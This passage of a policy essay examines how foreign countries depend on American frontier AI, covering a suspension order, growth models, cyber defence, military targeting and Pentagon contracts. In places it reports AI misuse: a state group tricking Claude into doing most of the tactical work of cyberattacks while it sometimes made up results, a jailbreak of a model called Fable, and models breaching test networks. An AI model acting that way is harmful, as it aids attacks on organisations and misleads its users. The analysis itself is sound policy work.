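Valentini's argument fits June 2026 best, because nobody gave foreigners a justification they could examine. James's applies better to the long-standing controls on chips than to a 19-day suspension. Beitz's would require deciding what share of frontier AI is fair, and the essay does not propose a share. The essay accepts that states have real security concerns and calls for them to restrict only truly strategic technologies.

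### Protection by withholding

Foreigners may be safer if some models stay restricted. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in tests the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system's core, and built working attacks on them. Kenyans use much the same browsers and operating systems as Americans. If everyone had received an unrestricted Astra on the same day, a Kenyan hospital with two computer technicians would probably have suffered more than an American bank with hundreds. Delaying unrestricted access gives software makers time to repair the flaws, and the repairs protect everyone who installs them.

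Republicans can accept this, since they object to uncontrolled power, not to every restriction. But withholding a model protects foreigners only if attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere and defenders abroad receive either the model or the repairs. According to Anthropic, the June order failed the first condition because freely available models could do what Amazon had made Fable do. The order also did badly on the second, since those it cut off included ENISA, whose job is to help Europeans defend their networks.

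Nationality is also a poor way to sort attackers from defenders. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a security engineer at a Dutch hospital. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that defenders gain most when as many of them as possible have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. Chinese models are only months behind, so defenders have a short head start. This favours vetting people by their work, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and including defenders abroad from the beginning.

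### Criteria, notice and appeal

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, calls the current arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime". Just before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The EU's AI Act shows that a government can publish at least its procedure, and RUSI contrasts the Act with the classified threshold in Trump's executive order.

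Published criteria would let outsiders check whether an order was justified. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, and officials would have had to explain why they acted anyway. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so government testers would need to do the scoring.

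Giving notice is harder, because warning customers also warns attackers. But the government could treat a model's dangerous functions separately. When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, already handles it instead. An emergency order could immediately redirect all requests about software flaws to Opus 4.8, and give customers 30 days' notice before suspending anything else. A bank in Jakarta could then keep using Fable 5 to summarise contracts while it looked for another supplier.

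An appeal would need a body willing to hear foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary process for challenging federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in June, arguing that officials had exceeded their powers. A small clinic in Kenya could hardly afford such a case, and it could not have won one within 19 days.

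These three changes would make the government's power less arbitrary, but foreigners would still have no part in writing the criteria, and Congress could change them. By Pettit's standard, an international agreement giving other governments a right to contest an order would be better. The EU might eventually bargain for one, but Kenya's hospitals would probably have to rely on an appeal process designed by American legislators.

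## Long-run dependence in growth and cyber defence

A country that depends on foreign AI can fall behind even if nobody cuts off its access. This was hardly true of social media. Facebook mattered to its users, but factories and farms could manage without it. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, about $165 billion, was roughly 0.15% of global output. AI is an input to production, like electricity or engineering. A country that uses it better than its neighbours can grow slightly faster every year, and part of what all these countries earn from AI goes to the owners of the models and chips.

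Small differences in growth rates add up because each year's growth builds on the last. Suppose two economies each produce $500 billion a year, and one grows at 2% a year and the other at 5%.

| | Growing at 2% | Growing at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Output after 10 years | $609 billion | $814 billion |
| Output after 20 years | $743 billion | $1,327 billion |
| Size after 20 years, compared with the start | 1.49 times | 2.65 times |

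The slower country is richer than it was, but the faster one now produces almost 80% more than it does. The slower country's doctors and engineers have more reason to emigrate. It has also lost bargaining power, because its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from half to 36%, and losing its customers would hurt a foreign supplier less.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

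In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how far such a gap could widen, and describes his conclusions as tentative. When all countries grow at the same rate, the American economy stays about eight times as large as the British one. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all human work. A country could then use its output to build more machines, which would produce still more output, so larger economies would grow faster.

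Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and t is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size. If k is 0.02, an economy of size 2 begins by growing at 4% a year and an economy of size 1 at 2%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
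| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 50.0 | 1.9 | 26.0 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25. Actual growth would have to slow before then, as energy, land or raw materials ran short.

The equation also leaves out trade between countries. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, could not outgrow the countries that produce the other 75% if they kept trading with each other. Davidson concludes that the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. An AI boom might raise the United States' share to that level, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

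The leader would also have to replace foreign products such as ASML's lithography machines. Davidson thinks it could do this gradually, and that a country growing so fast might accept a short slowdown in return for lasting dominance.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent each new technology, while others can imitate it, as DeepSeek did when it built on American training methods. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales abroad. Davidson thinks the leader probably couldn't outgrow the world without such restrictions, which would conflict with many American values. A US-led alliance might impose them on authoritarian countries, or a small group might impose them after seizing power in Washington. In the first case, Kenya's prospects would depend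 largely on whether the alliance let it in.

A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because few or no humans would know the secrets and spies would have few or no people to recruit. This could well protect the designs of new models, but not products that the leader sold abroad.

The leader would also need foreign resources, because AI can supply ideas and instructions but most of the world's workers, factories and minerals are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories, and most advanced manufacturing to take place abroad. As AI made thinking abundant, the resources that thinking could not replace would become more valuable. Chile, which mines about a quarter of the world's copper, might do well. But Chile's largest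 copper mine, Escondida, belongs mostly to BHP, an Australian company, so Chileans would gain mainly through wages and taxes.

### Who gets the profits

Ownership of AI itself also matters. Davidson expects a single American AI company to take most of what its German customers gain, whereas competition between several companies could leave most of the gain in Germany.

Suppose the best supplier's AI model adds $25 billion a year to a country's output, and the next-best supplier's model would add $21 billion. The better supplier can charge about $4 billion a year more than its rival before customers switch. Without a rival, it could charge almost the whole $25 billion, or even more if companies had forgotten how to work without AI. By limiting American prices, Chinese models could save such a country billions of dollars a year.

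Chipmakers have so far earned most of the profit. Nvidia made a profit of more than $100 billion in the year to January 2026, while Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Much of what a bank in Jakarta pays for Claude goes to the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power.

Foreigners can share in these profits by buying stock. Norway's oil fund, for example, owns more than 1% of Nvidia. But poor countries have little money to invest, and taxing the companies is difficult, as Canada found when it dropped its digital tax under American pressure.

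The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz see this as a central problem for developing countries. In a 2021 paper, they argue that AI could reverse much of what these countries have gained from world trade, because it saves labour, which poor countries have in abundance, and favours a few dominant companies in rich ones. A government can tax the winners from automation at home to compensate the losers. But if a Californian company automates work that people in Dhaka used to do, Bangladesh cannot tax the winners in California. Korinek and Stiglitz want international economic rules that would share the gains more widely. Their argument is theoretical, so it does not estimate how much poor countries could lose.

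### Estimates for the next ten years

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimate the effect on each region. They assume that AI raises American productivity by 1.5% over ten years in a low case and 4.3% in a high one. They then scale this gain for other regions according to three things:

- **Exposure** is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do.
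- **Preparedness** is a score for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- **Access** is 1 if a region can get all the AI technology it needs, and less if it cannot.

A region's productivity gain equals the American gain multiplied by the region's access, its preparedness relative to the American level, and its exposure relative to the American level. In construction and most services, for example, 47% of workers in low-income countries have highly exposed jobs, compared with 67% in the United States. The preparedness scores are 0.35 and 0.77 respectively. With full access, low-income countries would therefore get (0.35 × 0.47) / (0.77 × 0.67), or about 32%, of the American gain in those sectors.

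Cerutti and colleagues put the productivity gains into a model of the world economy with investment and trade, which makes the differences in total output smaller. The table shows how much AI adds to output after ten years if every region has full access.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Advanced economies outside the United States, the EU and Switzerland | 1.6% | 4.7% |
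| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

In the high case, AI adds about half a percentage point a year to American growth and a quarter of a point to growth in low-income countries. That difference is less than a tenth of the three points in the earlier example. Over ten years it would put the United States only 2.6% further ahead.

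In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halve access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. Output in those countries is about one percentage point lower on average than with full access, while rich countries and China are barely affected. The American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries.

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, also expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries in the near term. They studied 16 industries in 56 economies. Emerging economies gain less, partly because they do less of the knowledge-based work that AI helps with most.

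These estimates may well be too low. Cerutti and colleagues wrote in early 2025, when AI could do far less than it can now. Their high case is well below the 6.8% productivity gain that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel consider most likely. Cerutti and colleagues also assume a limited rise in productivity, so their model could not produce the runaway growth that Davidson describes.

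For foreigners, the model's more important omission is the money that would flow abroad. The model treats AI as a rise in productivity, not as a service that a country buys from abroad, and it leaves out foreign ownership of companies. If Kenyan companies paid half of their gains from AI to American suppliers, Kenyans would gain only half as much as the estimate suggests. On the other hand, the model predicts that the dollar would fall slightly as AI made American services cheaper, so people in poor countries would pay less for American goods.

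### How much production uses AI now

Many companies use AI, but few yet report large effects. In February 2026 the economists Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is close to a single year's gain in the IMF paper's high case for the United States.

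The effects on profits were also small. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, reported in January 2026 that 56% of the chief executives in its global survey had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, while only 12% had seen both.

Adoption figures depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania, even though companies in every member state can buy the same models.

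Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 64%, and the United States ranked 24th at 28%. A country can therefore use AI more widely than the United States does while owning much less of it.

Most economies, then, did not yet depend on AI in early 2026. If it had disappeared, most companies could have gone back to working as they had a few years before. They may depend on it more now. AI agents have improved, and Anthropic earned almost four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. A government that wants its companies to keep their options open still has time to act, but probably less than the surveys suggest.

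### National cyber defence

A country that does without AI gives up some growth, but it still faces attackers who use AI. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on its ministries and hospitals, and one succeeds. If AI makes attempts so cheap that attackers make 10,000, the country will suffer ten break-ins a year even though its defences are as good as before. It could get back to one a year if AI helped its defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

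Attacks are already becoming cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, cites a British finding that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 in early 2026. It also describes a real campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude into doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the group had to check the results because Claude sometimes made them up.

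Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. Companies in a country without it become easier to attack and less productive than foreign competitors. Defenders can use older models for much of their routine work, such as sorting through alerts or deciding which software to repair first. But Woodward and Rogoyski call this "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have better ones.

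The newest models are improving fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. A real attack would be harder, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

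OpenAI limits such abilities to defenders it has vetted, but their head start is short. Open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Defenders OpenAI hasn't vetted get the abilities at about the same time as attackers. The British government is using its head start. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in the defence of the government's own networks.

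Reports of real attacks appeared later than the test results. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. A country can therefore prevent many of these attacks without a frontier model, by installing updates and managing passwords properly. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection from spending on these basics than from training a model.

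AI also helps defenders in countries that have no AI of their own. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project repaired more than a thousand in one month. A Kenyan hospital that runs Linux gets those repairs free. But Kenya's own defenders have to find the flaws in software that a Kenyan contractor wrote for the tax office, or a database that a ministry has left open to the internet, and they would find more of these faults with a good model.

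Defenders must also avoid damaging the systems they protect, which matters little to attackers. A hospital that lets an AI agent change its systems might shut down a ward by mistake. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre expects attacks to grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A country therefore needs people who can test a frontier model's repairs, as well as access to the model.

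The platform precedent does not cover this dependence. A country could keep out the harm that spread on Facebook by banning it, but banning AI would not stop attackers abroad from using it against that country. Small states were vulnerable even before attackers had good AI. In 2022 criminals locked so many of Costa Rica's government computers that the president declared a national emergency.

### Cheap access or independence

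Foreigners may still gain more from cheap access to American and Chinese AI than they lose in independence. Countries have often grown rich by using foreign inventions. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology that already existed. Developers spend billions of dollars training a frontier model, which a clinic in Nairobi can then use for a few dollars. If the clinic has no specialist, a foreign model may help its patients more than anything Kenya could build.

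Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, express the trade-off as an equation. They work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity. A government chooses a level of openness, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation in international AI). The benefit of openness is g × ln(1 + kO), which rises more and more slowly, while the cost of exposure is p × O, which rises in a straight line. If α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, their conditions imply that the best level of openness is:

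O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

With the illustrative values α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 9 and λp = 1, the best level is 0.39. If an event like the American order of June 2026 doubled the government's estimate of the risk, raising λp to 2, the best level would fall to 0.14. Isolation would be best only if λp reached 4.5. This supports Singh and Sengupta's view that countries should manage their dependence instead of trying to end it.

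However, their equation leaves out how dependence grows. A company that has used foreign AI for ten years may find it much harder to stop than one that started last month. The harm from exposure would then grow faster than linearly, and a government might regret a level of openness that seemed sensible at first.

A rough calculation also favours access. Suppose AI adds 3%, the IMF paper's high case for emerging economies, to the output of a country that produces $500 billion a year, a gain of $15 billion a year. If losing AI would cost 4% of output a year, a year-long cut-off would have to be 75% likely every year to cancel the gain. If it would cost 20%, because the country used AI heavily and had no substitute, a 15% likelihood would be enough. But a country that used AI so heavily would probably have gained more than 3%, so the real threshold would be higher.

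The calculation ignores both payments to foreign suppliers and the political concessions a government might make to avoid being cut off. It also treats all years alike, although a supplier's government is most likely to cut a country off during a serious dispute, when the country may most need its cyber defences.

But a country can usually have both cheap access and some protection. A hundred copies of a large open model, with the chips to run them, would cost about $105 million to $175 million by the earlier estimate. That is at most 0.04% of a year's output for the country in the example, and roughly 0.1% for Kenya. Companies could keep using the best foreign models while ministries and hospitals kept the open model as a fallback.

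This fallback would protect growth better than cyber defence, because attackers might have a newer model. Relying on foreign AI is therefore probably worthwhile for most countries' economies, at least while several suppliers compete. It is riskier for their security, because cyber defenders would need the newest models soonest, and a small country would have the least power to insist on getting them.

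## Military force and intelligence: what the platform case lacked

Besides breaking into computers, a state can use AI to spy on people abroad or to choose what to bomb. Facebook could silence foreigners by deleting their accounts, expose them by losing their data, and endanger them by spreading calls for violence, but it could not bomb, detain or invade anyone. AI companies cannot either, but they supply frontier models to armed forces and intelligence agencies that can, and these may be the same models that civilians abroad use.

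### Platforms as a source of intelligence

The platforms did contribute to American power abroad, because they held foreigners' messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government target foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general procedures every year, and officials then choose the targets, who numbered about 292,000 in 2024. Under PRISM, a programme that Snowden revealed, internet companies had to hand over messages to and from a target's account. Officials may not target Americans this way, but they may keep many of the messages that Americans exchange with targets.

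Surveillance sometimes led to force. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who contacted whom and when. According to the Washington Post's account of Snowden's documents, an email from the wife of Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative, helped the CIA find and kill him in Pakistan in 2012. An internet company could hold the record that revealed someone's location but have no part in the decision to kill them.

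Europeans won some protection from this surveillance. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. The US government responded in 2022 by creating a review court for complaints from people in approved countries. The review court tells complainants that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which. The first countries approved were European and did not include Kenya.

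### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after protests, and Palantir, an American data company, replaced it (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026). The system now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Israel used Maven too, according to five people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

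On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, at least 123 of them children, according to Bloomberg. President Trump publicly blamed Iran, but Michigan Public (2026) reported within two weeks that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

Much of what went wrong could have happened without AI. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter describing how the school got onto a list of verified targets prepared before the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated information showed the building as part of a military base, although one analyst had reportedly questioned this as early as 2019. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN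 that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's own targeting software contained such warnings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also made deep cuts to an office that Congress created to prevent such mistakes.

The evidence against AI comes mainly from Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises these findings under a headline that goes well beyond them. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites another Bloomberg finding, that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, the retired general in its headline,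 was offering an opinion rather than evidence.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If the intelligence agency's data were wrong, even a program that worked perfectly could have recommended the school as a target. That leaves open whether the program made its recommendations too easy to accept.

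Maven also worked with Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). The parents in Minab are even less able to find out than Anthropic is.

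Critics of Maven often cite Pentagon data from 2024 showing that the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). These figures are old and concern recognising objects in images, so they have little bearing on the strike on a school that a database had listed as a military site.

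A 2019 strike in Syria is a clearer example of AI leading to an attack. According to Shabibi, American forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two farm workers and blew off a third man's arm. The American military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

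The families in Minab have had no more success. KEYT reports that investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the war, and that officials then decided to look further into failures that went back years. Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the findings, and the Pentagon still had not published them by late November. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court. The American law on compensating foreigners for military damage excludes combat. As with Facebook in Myanmar, the families depend on American senators such as Tim Kaine of Virginia to ask questions for them, though they cannot vote for those senators.

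### Decisions by companies in wartime

Sometimes a company's owner makes the military decision. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives were approaching Russian warships off Crimea when they lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, later clarified that Starlink had not covered Crimea and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it there, correcting early accounts that Musk had switched the service off. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, points out that Ukraine could not compel Musk to grant the request.

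Musk said activating the service would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. His refusal may have prevented a dangerous escalation, or it may have spared ships that went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Either way, the people whose lives were at stake had not elected him. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut existing coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called that report inaccurate.

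In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service, which gave the US government more control over it. During the Iran war, Planet Labs, which sells satellite images, agreed to a White House request to stop releasing most pictures of Iran and the surrounding area. Journalists trying to verify American accounts of air strikes lost a valuable source.

American data centres can also make the countries that host them targets in a war. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, that these centres served many kinds of customers, and that Iran named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. A hospital in Bahrain could lose the servers it relies on because the company that owns them also works for the Pentagon.

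### Anthropic and OpenAI at the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested whether an AI company could limit how its own government used its model. The company supplied Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but its contracts excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

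Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

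Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because of its refusal, but the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, and by May the Pentagon had deals with seven companies, including Google, for its classified networks. In October Palantir's technology chief said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir had replaced Google on Maven in the same way. Competition between suppliers protects a bank in Jakarta from high prices, but it also lets an army replace any supplier that objects to its plans.

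### Whom the surveillance terms protect

Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court described one of Anthropic's exceptions as a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, rules out intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. The table applies both companies' published wording to five people.

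| Person | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Protected | Protected |
| Permanent resident in Texas | Probably protected | Protected |
| Kenyan student in Boston | Unclear: lives in the US but is not American | Not named, though the Constitution gives some protection |
| American in Nairobi | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Kenyan nurse in Nairobi | Not protected | Not protected |

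Neither company hides this. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, but endorses "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" as part of defending democracies against autocratic enemies. There is a good reason to treat the two differently. A government that watches all its voters can find and intimidate its opponents, and may become impossible to remove, whereas spying on a foreign army does not threaten American elections.

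But this reason does not justify watching everyone in Kenya, which is also a democracy. If American officials knew which Kenyan politicians had secret debts or lovers, they could influence a Kenyan election. Amodei warns that AI can assemble scattered, harmless records into a complete picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. That would work just as well on Kenyans' records, which American law protects far less than Americans'. Until now, most foreigners have been protected because there were too few analysts to read their messages.

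OpenAI has a partial answer. The contract requires intelligence work to have a defined foreign intelligence purpose, which should exclude idle snooping, but such a purpose can cover a great deal. OpenAI also says the Pentagon has confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. This limit would protect foreigners more than any other term, since they are the NSA's main targets. But The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) found no proof that the limit is in the contract, because OpenAI has published only extracts. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, doubted that it was there. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

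Most of the public argument was about Americans. Critics attacked the word "intentionally" because it would permit incidental collection, in which an agency gathers Americans' messages while watching foreigners. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the government has often interpreted "applicable laws" to allow mass surveillance. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, was an exception. TechRadar quotes her as counting "civilians in conflict zones" among the biggest losers from the deal, because secrecy would make the effects of military AI harder to understand.

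The limits on autonomous weapons should help foreigners more, since American weapons are aimed mostly at them. Amodei says Anthropic set its limit because today's models are too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. He adds that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, so the objection could disappear as models improve. OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon directive it cites does not ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI also says its models can't be used for fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. Neither company's limit would have prevented the Minab strike if a person approved the target.

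Anthropic does not claim a right to judge individual strikes. *A statement from Dario Amodei* assigns operational decisions to the military and promises to keep supplying models during "major combat operations" for as long as the transition requires. This restraint is reasonable, because a company that approved or vetoed targets would have even more of the unaccountable power that Musk had over Ukraine. But it means foreigners cannot rely on the company to protect them from the government.

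### Coercion and the right to a say

Many philosophers think that coercing people creates stronger obligations than merely affecting them. Arash Abizadeh (2008) made the best-known argument of this kind about borders:

1. Coercion invades a person's autonomy, even when it takes the form of a threat that nobody carries out.
2. Democrats therefore hold that a state must justify its coercion to the people it coerces, through a process in which they can take part.
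3. Border guards use threats and force against foreigners as well as citizens.
4. So foreigners are entitled to take part in deciding how a state controls its borders.

David Miller (2010) rejected the third step. He argued that coercion forces someone to do a particular thing, whereas a border guard only prevents one thing and leaves other choices open. On his view, prevention needs a justification, but the person prevented does not need a vote. Abizadeh replied that the state still backs its refusal with physical force. Miller's distinction fits the American order of June 2026 fairly well, since the order stopped a Dutch hospital from using Fable 5 but did not make it do anything. The distinction does not help a state that tells a government to change its policy or face bombing.

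Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel use coercion to explain why people owe more to their fellow citizens than to foreigners. Blake (2001) argues that every state owes foreigners the conditions for an autonomous life. But it owes economic equality only to the people it coerces through taxes and property law, because it must justify that coercion to them. Nagel (2005) adds that a state claims to act in its citizens' name and expects them to accept its laws as their own. It does neither with foreigners, so it owes them only humanitarian duties, including respect for their most basic rights.

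A. J. Julius objected that, under Nagel's argument, a ruler who governed people by bare force, without claiming to act for them, would apparently owe them less than one who claimed legitimate authority. An air force that bombs a town claims no authority over its residents, so Nagel's theory gives them no claim to a say, even though they face more extreme coercion than any taxpayer.

Robert Goodin (2007) bases his case on affected interests, so it does not depend on coercion. He argues that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until the voters have chosen, so the electorate must include everyone whom any possible choice might affect. That could mean the whole world. Because no such electorate exists, Goodin suggests limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. Miller objects that democracy also needs a stable group of people who trust each other enough to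 accept losing a vote, and that a worldwide electorate would not be such a group.

None of these arguments was about AI, but they would give roughly the following results.

| | Person harmed through a platform | Person under AI-backed force |
|---|---|---|
| Abizadeh | No claim to a say unless someone also coerces them | A part in making the policy |
| Miller | Reasons, and respect for basic rights | Much stronger reasons, but no vote in the hegemon's elections |
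| Blake | The conditions for an autonomous life | A justification of that particular coercion |
| Nagel | Humanitarian duties | The same, unless the hegemon claims authority over them |
| Goodin | A vote in principle, otherwise protection or compensation | The same |

Abizadeh's argument best explains why the two people in the table might deserve different treatment. When Facebook changes what its users see, it affects millions of people in different ways, and most of them can ignore it or leave. People can reasonably demand that the company explain itself and repair the damage it does. The Rohingya villagers are a hard case because they could not leave and suffered terrible violence. But Myanmar's army inflicted that violence, and the villagers' claim to a say was mainly against their own state.

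People under American bombs cannot leave their relationship with the United States, which harms them deliberately. The same officials choose the targets, investigate the mistakes and decide whether to publish the results, so an explanation is not enough. Someone else needs the power to contest the officials' decisions.

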